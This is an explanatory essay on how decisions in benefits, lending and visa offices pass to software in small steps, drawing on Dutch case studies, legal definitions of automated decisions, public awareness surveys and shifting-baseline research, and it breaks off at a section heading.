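# How publics notice, or fail to notice, the gradual delegation of decisions to software

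## What does it mean to hand decisions to software by degrees?

Governments and companies decide whether to pay someone a benefit, grant a loan, invite an applicant to interview or issue a visa. For most of the twentieth century an official or a clerk with a file made these decisions. Software now takes part in many of them and makes some from start to finish. Offices rarely handed over a whole decision in one step. Typically an office bought a system to store its records, later had it check those records, then let it propose an outcome, and eventually stopped asking anyone to confirm the proposal.

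Gradual delegation is the transfer of a decision from people to software in steps, each small compared with the total. Whether the people affected notice the transfer matters for politics as well as psychology. Officials and firms can treat public silence as acceptance, even when people are silent because they don't know there is anything to object to.

### Decisions, automation and levels of control

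A consequential decision is one that changes a person's money, liberty, health, work or legal position. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) limits the phrase to seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, which include public benefits. The list omits policing and prisons, although a decision to arrest or release someone changes that person's liberty. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

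Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a consequential decision, or to produce a score, ranking or recommendation that largely settles it. Including these scores, rankings and recommendations in the definition is contested. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024) examines the systems that European authorities use in migration and asylum, and argues that the category of solely automated decisions misses most of them. In practice, the software sorts, scores and advises, and an official makes the final decision.

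It helps to think of delegation as a scale instead of a yes or no. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) showed representative samples of the Swiss population four positions on that scale and asked which would be best for decisions such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis.

| Level of human control | The option that survey respondents could choose | Common name |
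|---|---|---|
| A human decides alone | Only a human decides, and AI plays no part | None |
| A human decides with software's help | A human decides, and AI advises on the best choice | Human in the loop |
| Software decides and a human may step in | AI decides, but a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | Human on the loop |
| Software decides alone | AI decides independently and automatically | Full automation |

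Baumann and colleagues give two different accounts of the level in the row about stepping in. Their respondents read that a human should *always* check, but elsewhere the paper describes this level as AI decisions with "possible" human intervention. These arrangements are very different, even though an office where someone may look at a case can have the same software and organisation chart as one where someone looks at every case.

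Nominal review is human sign-off that exists on paper but seldom changes the software's result. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that human review must be "more than a token gesture". Colorado's legislators went further and defined "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and the training to review it, must consider the primary evidence, must understand the main factors behind the output, and must not default to it. But the statute grants such a review only after a bad outcome, on request, and "to the extent commercially reasonable".

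An outsider can verify a reviewer's authority and training from documents, but can tell whether the reviewer defaults to the software's output only from their behaviour over many cases. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026), which is mainly about people who take advice from chatbots, also defines delegation in much the same way, by what people do. It says delegation begins when someone adopts a system's recommendation into a consequential decision with little verification or comparison of alternatives, so asking for background information doesn't yet count. The paper adds that in high-volume settings human supervision can become a rubber stamp, because the person in charge lacks the time, information or incentive to contest the system's output.

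### Why the transfer usually comes in steps

The classic account of this process is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), which follows two Dutch public services over several decades. It starts from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, an official such as a welfare worker, tax inspector or police officer who meets citizens face to face and has discretion over how a rule applies to them. Bovens and Zouridis argue that computers moved this discretion, in two stages, from these officials to the people who design the systems.

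The office that awarded student grants is the better documented of their cases. Its officials once knew many of their applicants and had enormous discretion. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded he could pay for his own education. The first computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and initially they only stored information and printed the officials' decisions.

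Printing turned out to matter. To print decisions from a template, the office had to sort decisions into categories. Once it had categories, it could assess cases by a standard method, and once the method was standard, it knew exactly which facts it needed and could collect them on a standard form. Bovens and Zouridis state the general rule: automating one step in a process forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it. Each piece of standardisation then made the next piece of automation easier. (The number of applicants was also growing, which pushed the same way.)

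By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed, an example of nominal review some forty years before the current arguments about AI. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment process in detail, and form processors replaced the allocating officers. The computer now decided and printed the letter without any input from staff, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. The paper calls this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials still take part but work at a screen that leaves them little to decide. From about 1996 applicants increasingly entered their own data and the system drew on other agencies' records, so even the form processors began to disappear. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, the remaining staff design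 and maintain the software, manage production, or answer questions and complaints.

The change also had benefits. An expert system cannot judge people by whether they came by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies that found decisions were legally sounder where software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where support was incomplete, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. If this holds generally, the transition is riskiest in the middle, when an office can also most plausibly claim that humans are still in charge.

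The process is not always slow. Bovens and Zouridis's other case is Dutch traffic fines. Police, prosecutors and courts computerised their records from the late 1970s but went on judging each offence individually. In 1990 a new law and information system changed that at once. Cameras recorded the speeding car, a central agency turned the data into a fine, and no human judged the case unless the driver appealed. These are only two cases from one country, and Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large "decision-making factories" that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar files. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way.

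Decisions can also pass to software gradually through function creep, in which an organisation acquires a tool or a body of data for one purpose and then uses it for others. The Dutch student grants system, for example, came to use income data that people had reported for tax purposes. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. On this view, a series of extensions looks like more of the same but together they change what kind of system it is, and people who use the term are usually demanding a debate that never took place.

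An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, objects that this makes creep sound like an exception. It argues that the possibility of new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so expansion is how they normally work. The disagreement matters for judging what a public could have seen, because a system's original announcement gives people a rough idea of what they are getting if creep is a lapse, but rather little idea if it is normal.

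Finally, some steps are hard to reverse. Once the Dutch agencies had automated, they no longer had the hundreds of case managers who knew how to judge an application without the software. An office can switch off a scoring tool in an afternoon, but rebuilding a trained staff takes years, and the managers who would have to ask for the money may never have worked in an office with such a staff.

### One office, five steps

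A hypothetical benefits office can illustrate the sequence. It pays 40,000 people and employs ten caseworkers, who review claims and stop payments to people who no longer qualify.

1. The office moves its paper files onto computers. Caseworkers choose which files to review, as before.
2. The software flags files that break a fixed rule, for instance savings above the legal limit. Caseworkers look at the flagged files first.
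3. A risk score replaces the flags. The software ranks all 40,000 claimants each month, and caseworkers see only the top 1,000.
4. The software sends each of those 1,000 people a letter that stops the payment, unless a caseworker cancels the letter within five days.
5. The office cuts its caseworkers from ten to one.

Suppose a proper check of a file takes an hour and a caseworker has 140 working hours a month. At step four, the ten caseworkers have 1,400 hours for 1,000 letters, so they can check every one. At step five, the remaining caseworker can check 140, and the other 860 go out unchecked. Under the office's written procedure, which is the same in both months, the software decides and a human may step in.

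Someone who follows Bovens and Zouridis might say the office delegated the decision as early as step one, because the fields on the electronic form already determine which facts about a claimant can count. Most people would find that too strict, and Colorado's legislators expressly excluded databases from their definition of automated decision-making technology.

Step three has a better claim. After it, 1,000 people face a review that month, 39,000 have no chance of one, and no human chose who would be in which group. Colorado's statute counts a ranking if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, though it exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and a benefits office might well invoke that exemption. The British Home Office argued that choosing whom to examine is different from deciding what happens to them. It was defending a tool that sorted visa applicants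 into three risk levels between 2015 and 2020, partly by nationality. According to Palmiotto, the department maintained that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Yet an applicant's level determined how hard officials looked, and people who look harder find more reasons to refuse.

Others would say step four, because from then on the payment stops if the caseworker does nothing, whereas before it would have continued. A person who cares most about whether anyone could realistically have prevented a mistake will choose step five. That choice is awkward because step five is a budget cut and involves no new software, so an official who keeps a list of the office's automated systems would have nothing to add that month.

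Courts and legislators disagree in similar ways. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends. That reasoning could apply to step three, but Palmiotto doubts that it will transfer easily to offices where staff keep some discretion. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* calls a decision solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which probably separates step five from step four, at least for the 860. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that since February 2026 British law has generally permitted such decisions with safeguards, where it previously banned them with exceptions. An office whose decisions don't count as solely automated therefore avoids those particular safeguards.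 The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, added material to its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), to help organisations work out whether their decisions count.

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) explains why the line is so hard to draw. Real decisions have several stages, some manual and some automatic, and Article 22 gives little help in locating "the decision" among them. An office may also provide adequate human input overall but none for some people, such as the 860. In her review of the paper for the law journal Jotwell, Mireille Hildebrandt considers the law's focus on the final decision perhaps the most serious fault, because earlier automated stages shape the choices that the last person in the chain can see.

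People who disagree about the benefits office agree on the facts but differ on whether deciding means choosing whom to examine, setting what happens by default, or keeping the power to reverse the outcome. Perhaps no single step was the delegation, and the office handed over the decision across all five. In that case, there was no single day on which a newspaper could have reported it.

### What "noticing" can mean

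Noticing covers at least three kinds of knowledge. Awareness is knowing that software is used for a kind of decision, recognition is knowing that it was used in one's own case, and perception of change is seeing that it decides more than it used to. Claimants at the benefits office can have any one of these without the others.

A claimant may have read that benefits offices use risk scores. When a letter bearing an official's name stops her payment, she assumes that this official studied her file. She has awareness, but neither recognition nor a perception of change. Another claimant rings to complain, and a clerk tells him that "the system" sent his letter by itself. He now has recognition, but he thinks this was a malfunction and still believes that caseworkers normally decide. A third is sure that computers run far more of life than they did when she was young, and names banks and airlines,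 but thinks people still read the forms at the benefits office. She perceives the general change but misses the instance that affects her.

A fourth combination may be the most important. A man who first claims benefits after step four knows that software selects cases and that it selected his, but he perceives no change because he has never dealt with the office when it worked differently. Researchers who asked him whether he knows that software helps decide about benefits would count him as fully informed.

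The three also require different evidence. A survey question can measure awareness. To measure recognition, researchers have to compare what people believe about their own case with records of what the office actually did, which outsiders seldom have. Perception of change is harder still to measure, because people judge change against a past state that they may misremember.

### Nothing to see, or a new normal

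Suppose that most people have not noticed the five steps. There are two rival explanations.

One reason people fail to notice is that nothing visible changes. When software ranks files inside an office, the letters people receive look the same as before, and nobody announces that staff now open the files in a different order. Palmiotto observes that in most cases the public learns of such systems only after they have infringed someone's rights and journalists or campaigners have taken up the matter. Some designs make discovery even less likely. Norway's immigration directorate automates only approvals of certain residence and citizenship applications and sends the rest to a caseworker, so an applicant who is quickly approved has little reason to ask who made the decision.

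The other explanation is that people saw the steps, but their idea of normal moved with each one. They judged each month's office against the previous month's, so they never saw much difference, even though the first office and the last have little in common. Researchers call this a shifting baseline.

The two explanations make different predictions. If the change was hidden, people who are told about it should learn something new and react much as they would to a change made yesterday. If people's baseline shifted, they will say they knew, and will react only when someone compares the present with the past. In that case, claimants who remember having a named caseworker should see more change than recent claimants do. The remedies also differ, because disclosure helps against concealment but does little for someone who has already read the notice and found it ordinary.

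The Dutch student grants show how hard it can be to tell the two explanations apart afterwards. Bovens and Zouridis call the transformation "insidious" and report that no explicit debate on its desirability ever took place, which sounds like concealment, but politicians approved the investments and rule changes, and the Student Finance Act of 1986 was a public law. Students complained in large numbers in the 1990s, so they had noticed something, though perhaps only that the service was bad. Nobody in that account asked them whether they thought a person or a computer had assessed their application. A third possibility is that some people noticed, remembered how things were, and preferred the new arrangement, and their silence would look the same from outside.

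Both explanations can be true at once because the public is made up of groups that see different things. The caseworkers see every step from inside and are the most likely to notice the change as a whole, until step five removes nine of the ten. Claimants see only letters, and the 39,000 whom the ranking passes over in a given month don't get one. Voters who have never claimed a benefit may know of the system only from a line in a budget or a promise to reduce fraud, yet they elect the people who approve it.

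## How many people know that software helps decide about them?

In autumn 2024, 93% of people in the UK had heard of driverless cars, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Driverless cars were not yet part of daily life there, whereas several million people were claiming Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The figures come from *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey of 3,513 people that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with data and AI, ran with the Alan Turing Institute. This survey is the most useful place to start because it asked about eight particular uses of AI, while most polls ask about AI in general.

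The researchers invited 5,650 members of a standing panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random, and 62% took part between 25 October and 24 November. Nearly all answered online, but interviewers telephoned 222 who did not use the internet or preferred to talk. The researchers invited extra people with low incomes, weak digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, because ordinary samples contain too few people from these groups to analyse separately. They then weighted the answers to match the UK population. They gave respondents a definition of AI, told them that all eight technologies use it to some degree, and asked whether they had come across each one.

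| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Its place in UK life, according to the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% | Not yet part of everyday experience |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | In use |
| Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT | 61% | 40% of people had used one |
| Assessing the risk of cancer from a scan | 50% at most | In use |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 7% of people had used one |
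| Robotic care assistants | 24% | Not yet part of everyday experience |
| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | 24% | In use |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | In use |

Awareness does not seem to depend on how much a system can affect someone. Nearly everyone knew of police facial recognition, which can lead to someone losing their liberty, so the most powerful systems are not always the least known. But robotic care assistants, which few people can have encountered, were exactly as well known as loan assessment software, even though lenders have used statistical formulas to assess loans for decades. Awareness of the welfare and loan systems was also about the same as in the institute's first survey in 2022/23, although more public services had adopted such systems since then and people had become more concerned about them. The two surveys questioned different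 people, and the first left out Northern Ireland, so they could have missed a small rise.

Ignorance of AI itself can't explain this. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026, and 97% said they were at least aware of AI. Presumably most people picture something other than decision-making software when they hear the word. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a report from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots and one in ten named robots or science fiction.

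### Why some uses are better known than others

In May 2018 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published a survey showing that Germans knew little about algorithms and were uneasy about them. It then commissioned a larger survey across the 28 countries in the EU at the time. *What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms* (Grzymek and Puntschuh 2019) reports the answers of 10,960 people aged 14 to 65, who filled in an online questionnaire between 18 September and 1 October 2018. Of these, 15% had never heard of algorithms and another 33% had heard the word but did not know what it meant.

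The questionnaire also listed seven fields that already used algorithms. Personalised advertising was the best known, at 47%, followed by dating sites at 42%. Only 36% knew that algorithms help to assess creditworthiness, 31% that they preselect job applicants and 22% that they help to diagnose diseases. A fifth of respondents did not know about any of the seven. Among the six largest countries, Britain had the highest share who recognised none of the fields, at 28%, compared with 10% in Poland.

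*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke, Farzan and colleagues, 2023) questioned 1,566 residents of Pittsburgh and the surrounding county in April and May 2021. By then, local agencies had software to control traffic lights and to help them screen child welfare cases, assess defendants before trial and allocate rehousing. When respondents saw a list of such tools, 52% had heard of the smart traffic lights and 29% of a predictive policing tool. The rest were much less familiar.

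Grzymek and Puntschuh suggest that people know best the uses whose effects they see in everyday life or that the media cover heavily. Someone who looks at shoes online and then sees shoe adverts for a week can work out what happened, but a credit score leaves no such trace. Pittsburgh's traffic lights could be well known for either reason, since drivers meet them daily. Driverless cars must be well known in Britain because of media coverage, since hardly anyone there could have seen one. The media first took up large language models in December 2022, and less than two years later 61% of the British public were familiar with them.

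Among Pittsburgh respondents who had heard of public algorithms, 48% said they had heard of them from the news, 26% from a classroom or workshop, and 24% from their own experience or that of a friend or relative. Respondents could choose more than one source.

Media coverage fits the figures as an explanation, but these surveys did not test it. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes police facial recognition as well covered and the welfare and loan tools as less visible in public discussion, but it did not count news stories. Some topics may also be easier to remember because they are easier to picture, but only a quarter of people had heard of robotic care assistants, which are also easy to picture.

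### Having heard of it, and knowing it happened to you

All of these figures measure awareness. It is harder to ask people whether they recognize these uses of software when they experience them. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about personal experience only for large language models and mental health chatbots. It left out the other uses, such as AI in loan decisions, because people would probably find it hard to say whether they had experienced them. This was sensible, since people can only guess at a question they can't answer.

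In *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), an early study of forty Facebook users, Eslami and colleagues compared people's beliefs with what the software had done. They built a tool that showed each participant all their friends' posts alongside the ones Facebook's software had selected. More than half of the participants had not known that any selection took place. Some had taken a friend's absence from the feed as a sign that the two of them weren't close. They had noticed an effect of the software but attributed it to a person. A benefits claimant who assumes that an official studied her file makes the same kind of mistake about a more important decision. Forty people are too few to show how common the mistake was, and a government office would be harder to check than Facebook, where users could open their own accounts for the researchers.

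For government systems, the nearest equivalent comes from China. *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies the country, reports a survey of 2,209 internet users aged 14 to 65, conducted between February and April 2018. It asked about social credit, a family of schemes that rate the trustworthiness of people and organisations. The researchers knew which 42 localities had a government pilot scheme, so they could check people's answers against the facts. About 43% of respondents lived in one of those places, but only 11% of that group knew they were part of a government pilot. By contrast, more than 80% of all respondents said they used a commercial scheme, which gave people with good scores visible perks such as rentals without a deposit.

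MERICS takes the 11% as a hint that the pilots had not got very far, and this may well be right, since someone can live in a pilot city without having a score. But several dozen people also apparently reported being in a pilot in places where the researchers knew of none, which MERICS doesn't discuss. Overall, 7% of respondents, or about 155 people, said they were part of a government pilot, but 11% of those living in pilot areas is only about 105 people, and rounding can't account for the whole difference. The extra respondents may have moved house, confused a commercial score with an official one, or guessed.

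In the United States, pollsters have tested whether people recognise AI in products they use every day. Gallup (2025), working with Telescope, an organisation that backs technology projects, surveyed 3,975 US adults between 26 November and 4 December 2024. Only 36% said they had used a product containing AI in the previous week, but when asked about six common products that rely on AI, 99% had used at least one. The press release concludes that almost two-thirds of Americans are unaware that they use AI.

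That conclusion is a bit strong, because the gap between 36% and 99% reflects both ignorance of what software does and disagreement over what counts as AI. Someone who listens to a streaming service every evening may know that software chooses the next song but not call it AI. Gallup's two questions can't separate these explanations. The questions also cover products people choose to use, not software that helps decide a claim or a loan application.

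Pew Research Center asks Americans how often they interact with AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 36% thought they did so at least several times a day, 30% between several times a week and once a day, and 34% less often. In August 2024, 27% of the 5,410 adults Pew surveyed had said at least several times a day. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares that 27% with the 79% of AI experts who thought that people in the United States interact with AI that often.

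The difference between 79% and 27% is not a reliable measure of the public's error, because the experts were guessing about other people, the public were guessing about themselves, and nobody logged what any of them did. Experts may also count a spam filter or a route planner as an interaction when other people would not. Frequency is also a poor guide to consequential decisions, which are rare in any one life. A person whose bank scores her once in five years counts as having almost no interaction with that software, however much the score matters to her.

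The rise from 27% to 36% probably has a lot to do with chatbots. In August 2024, a third of US adults said they had used one, and in February 2026 about half said they used them, although Pew changed the question in between. People who talk to a chatbot know it, so more people can report daily contact with AI without knowing any more about the software that screens their job applications.

Many people have a general sense that software affects them. In Pittsburgh, 56% said that public algorithms had at least some impact on matters such as their safety, health or finances, but only 8% said they knew of one that their local government used. In Pew's 2024 survey, 59% of Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. These people would not be surprised to learn that software helped make a decision about them, but they don't know which decisions to ask about.

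### How the question shapes the answer

The Pittsburgh figure of 8% comes from the first of two questions about awareness. Lin and colleagues first asked whether people knew of any algorithms that the city and county used "to make or help make decisions in the public sector". 8% said yes, 25% were unsure and the rest said no. They then showed the same people the list of tools and asked which ones they had heard of before taking the survey. This time 66% had heard of at least one, and 52% had heard of the smart traffic lights.

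Part of the difference arises because people find it easier to recognise a name than to recall one. Vocabulary probably matters too, since a driver who has read about the new traffic lights has no particular reason to associate them with "algorithms", let alone "decisions". Some respondents may also have ticked a name only because it sounded plausible.

Britain has a similar pair of numbers, though from different surveys. According to Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds*, 75% of 1,000 UK adults surveyed for a 2026 report could not name any current use of AI in the public sector. The figure deserves some caution because Appian, which sells automation software, commissioned the work. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute had already found that nine in ten people had heard of facial recognition in policing, which is a public-sector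 use of AI. Most of those who could name nothing must therefore have heard of at least one example.

The prompted figures show what people recognize when reminded, but the unprompted figures are probably the better guide to whether a claimant will think of software when a letter tells her that her payment has stopped, because she won't have a list of systems to remind her.

People also learn from survey prompts. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 82% of respondents had never heard of AI in welfare decisions before the questionnaire introduced it. Respondents were then asked how beneficial and how concerning they found it, and 47% thought it beneficial while 59% were concerned. Most were therefore giving a first reaction to a short description.

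The description can also fail to cover the relevant system. A claimant who knew all about the risk ranking in the hypothetical benefits office could truthfully say she had never heard of AI that assesses eligibility, because she thought of the software as deciding whose eligibility to check.

Overclaiming would inflate measured awareness. Grzymek and Puntschuh consider their respondents' accounts of their own knowledge quite credible, and cite earlier research showing that most people don't feign knowledge in surveys. But all seven fields on their list were real, as were all eight uses on the Ada Lovelace Institute's, so neither survey could detect people who claimed to know items they didn't. Adding an invented item, as survey researchers sometimes do, would have helped measure this. The several dozen Chinese respondents who reported unrecorded pilots suggest that mistaken claims do occur,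 and where true awareness is around 10%, an error of a few percentage points is a large part of the result.

Differences between groups may partly reflect how readily people say they know something. In the Bertelsmann survey, 11% of men and 5% of women said they knew a lot about algorithms. Grzymek and Puntschuh point to research on political surveys in which women chose "don't know" more often than men and guessed less when they were unsure. Men may know more about algorithms or may be quicker to say so, and self-assessment alone can't show which. A test with right and wrong answers is a better measure of knowledge. For Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, respondents had to identify six common uses of AI. Many Americans recognised some of them, but fewer identified all six.

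The name researchers use for the technology also affects how familiar people find it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer and colleagues (2022) showed each participant one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model". They then asked how much participants agreed with statements such as that they encounter it in everyday life. The term explained 44% of the variance in familiarity. Compared with "artificial intelligence", "computer program" was much more familiar, "algorithm" somewhat more familiar, and "sophisticated statistical model" less familiar. People also saw AI as more human-like than a computer program. Terms can also affect choices. In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) found across two experiments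 that people preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot".

So the Ada Lovelace Institute might have recorded more than 24% for loans if it had asked about a computer program that checks whether applicants are likely to repay. Nobody knows how much more, because Langer and colleagues measured how familiar words feel to volunteers on an online research platform, not whether the public knows about a particular system. But their result does mean that comparing these surveys can't show that awareness has fallen. In the 2018 Bertelsmann survey, which asked about "algorithms", 36% knew about their use in credit checks. In the 2024 British survey, which asked about "AI", 24% knew about its use in loans. The two surveys also covered different populations and used different lists.

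### Who knows least

Awareness differs most consistently by education. In the Bertelsmann survey, 31% of the least educated respondents could not pick out any field where algorithms were used, against 12% of the most educated. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) compares 25 countries, and in most of them people with more education were more likely to have heard a lot about AI. Men were more likely than women to have heard a lot in about half of the countries, and the gap was large in some, such as Hungary (49% of men and 27% of women).

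Differences between rich and poor countries are larger still. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI ranged from 53% in Japan to 12% in Kenya, with a median of 34% across the 25 countries. India and Kenya were the only two where fewer than half had heard even a little. In every country, people who were online almost constantly knew more, as one would expect if awareness depends on media coverage. Nearly all the detailed surveys of particular uses come from countries near the top of this range. In Kenya, many people surveyed about AI in loan decisions would never have heard of AI at all.

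General awareness of AI falls steeply among older people. In DSIT's survey, 84% of those aged 16 to 19 said they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI, compared with 48% of those aged 55 to 64 and 9% of those aged 85 or over. The survey included paper questionnaires, so the low figure for the oldest group is not just a result of leaving out people who are offline. However, young people can be the least informed about software used in consequential decisions. Europeans aged 16 to 25 knew more than older people about software that selects adverts and dating partners, but they were the age group least likely to know that algorithms assess creditworthiness (27%) or preselect job applicants (29%). Many of them were about to apply for their first job or loan.

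In Pittsburgh, residents who had contact with any local government service were 2.8 times as likely to know of a public algorithm as those who had none. For particular services, the ratio ran from 1.2 for transport to 14.6 for public housing. Non-White respondents were 1.87 times as likely to be aware as White ones, and city residents were twice as likely as people in the suburbs. In the Chinese survey, by contrast, nine in ten people living in a pilot area did not know they were part of a pilot. The two results are compatible if people learn about an algorithm only by dealing with someone, such as a housing officer or a neighbour who has been through the process. They have no one to learn from when a city government assigns a score without telling anyone.

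The Pittsburgh ratios are also less impressive than they sound. If 8% of all residents knew of an algorithm, and people in contact with services were 2.8 times as likely to know as everyone else, then at most about 22% of people in contact with services knew. The question was whether people "interact with" a service, which could include landlords and social workers as well as tenants, so some of the higher awareness may come from people who work with the system and are not subject to it.

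The people with the most at stake are also the hardest to survey. Lin and colleagues emailed members of a volunteer research registry, and 19.6% completed the survey. Members who had not given an email address tended to be older, African American and less educated. Weighting corrects for their numbers by counting similar respondents more heavily, but it assumes that an older Black resident who volunteers for research and answers emails knows about as much as one who does neither. If the missing people know less, even the 8% figure is too high.

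## Do people notice slow change?

Surveys of which systems people have heard of measure what they know at one moment. Whether people would notice software doing a little more each year depends on what they compare the present with. Almost all the research on that comes from other fields. Ecologists have studied how people perceive fish, birds and weather, and psychologists have studied how they perceive photographs, coloured dots and small acts of cheating.

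The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the problem in a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the new scientists take the smaller stocks as normal. Each scientist can therefore measure the decline over one career accurately while the profession overlooks most of the total decline.

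Pauly's remedy was to treat old stories as evidence. A colleague's grandfather, who fished between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, had complained that bluefin tuna got tangled in his mackerel nets. A scientist who started work decades later would have had little reason to suspect that tuna ever swam there.

### Two kinds of forgetting

*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two meanings of Pauly's phrase. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people forget their own experience and believe things were always roughly as they are now.

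They also set conditions for claiming to have found either kind of amnesia. The thing in question must have changed, and the changes people perceive must match the record. If perceptions then differ by age or experience, generational amnesia may be at work. If people who lived through the change believe that present conditions also held in the past, it may be personal amnesia. Without an independent record, a researcher can't distinguish a young person who has missed a decline from an old person who remembers a decline that never happened.

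Researchers have since tested the generational form many times. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) covers 73 studies with 77 measures of how people perceive environmental change. Of these measures, 64 showed a clear difference by age, and on 55 of the 64, older people described a richer past or reported more decline than younger people. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23 measures) and weaker for climate (24 of 31, with another 11 unclear). Among Italian fishers, the youngest generation named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest.

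The count is less conclusive than it sounds because it gives a tiny age difference the same weight as a huge one, and about four in five measures came from farmers, fishers and others who earn their living from nature. Soga and Gaston also suspect that some fisheries researchers who found no age gap never published their results. All 73 studies questioned people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people over the years. An age gap might therefore mean that a population's idea of normal declines over time, or only that people who grew up in different conditions see things differently.

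Knowledge seems to help people notice slow change. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues asked members of the British public about long-term changes in ten bird species and compared the answers with historical counts. Younger people were generally worse at recognising the changes, but knowledge and personal experience of nature could make up for this, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020).

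For *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (2021), Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed 44 people who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England, some of them volunteers. Experience had no significant effect on how many birds they thought there were, had been or should be. The researchers calculated that even if a larger sample showed an effect, it would be too small to matter in practice. One plausible reason is that these people work with counts and don't have to rely on memory, although 44 interviews can't establish that.

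### How fast normal moves

Pauly's process takes a career. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) suggests that ordinary people may reset their idea of normal much faster. Moore and colleagues used what people bother to mention to infer which past they compare the weather with when they call it unusual.

Researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets sent by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and identified those about weather by searching for a list of words. They calculated each county's average temperature for each week of the year from 1981 to 1990. Since then, some counties had warmed in some weeks of the year, while others had barely changed or had cooled. The researchers could therefore compare weeks that were equally far from the 1980s average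 in places where such temperatures were new and places where they had become common. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, season and the number of Twitter users.

People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. Cold weeks that were 3°C below the 1980s average prompted extra tweets at first, but the effect disappeared in counties that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. It disappeared even sooner for hot, humid weeks, though the smaller sample made that estimate less precise. Moore and colleagues concluded that people compare today's weather with the weather of roughly two to eight years ago, and mostly with that of two to four years ago.

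People might have commented less because better coats or air conditioners had stopped the cold and heat from troubling them. To check, Moore and colleagues used software to score how positive or negative people's wording was in tweets that did *not* mention weather. Unusual cold and humid heat worsened this measure of mood, and still did so after five to ten years of repeated exposure, even though people had stopped remarking on the weather.

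The team then applied the two-to-eight-year baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. By 2100, the United States is much warmer than in the late twentieth century, but years seem only slightly warm compared with what people would by then consider normal, and about a quarter feel cooler than expected.

This is the best evidence that a baseline can move within a few years, but it is indirect. The tweets cover less than three years, so the researchers inferred the longer window by comparing counties with different histories rather than tracking how individuals' sense of normal changed. Tweets also record what people found worth saying, which may differ from what they remember. A man who no longer tweets about a mild December may still remember the snow of his childhood but think others are tired of the subject. Moore and colleagues limit the result to average temperatures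 and suspect that floods, storms and wildfires are harder to get used to.

In what they describe as an initial investigation, they found one sign that the moving baseline affects opinion as well as conversation. Belief in climate change across counties was related to how unusual local temperatures had been by the recent standard, even after they accounted for total warming since the 1980s.

### The lake that froze or did not

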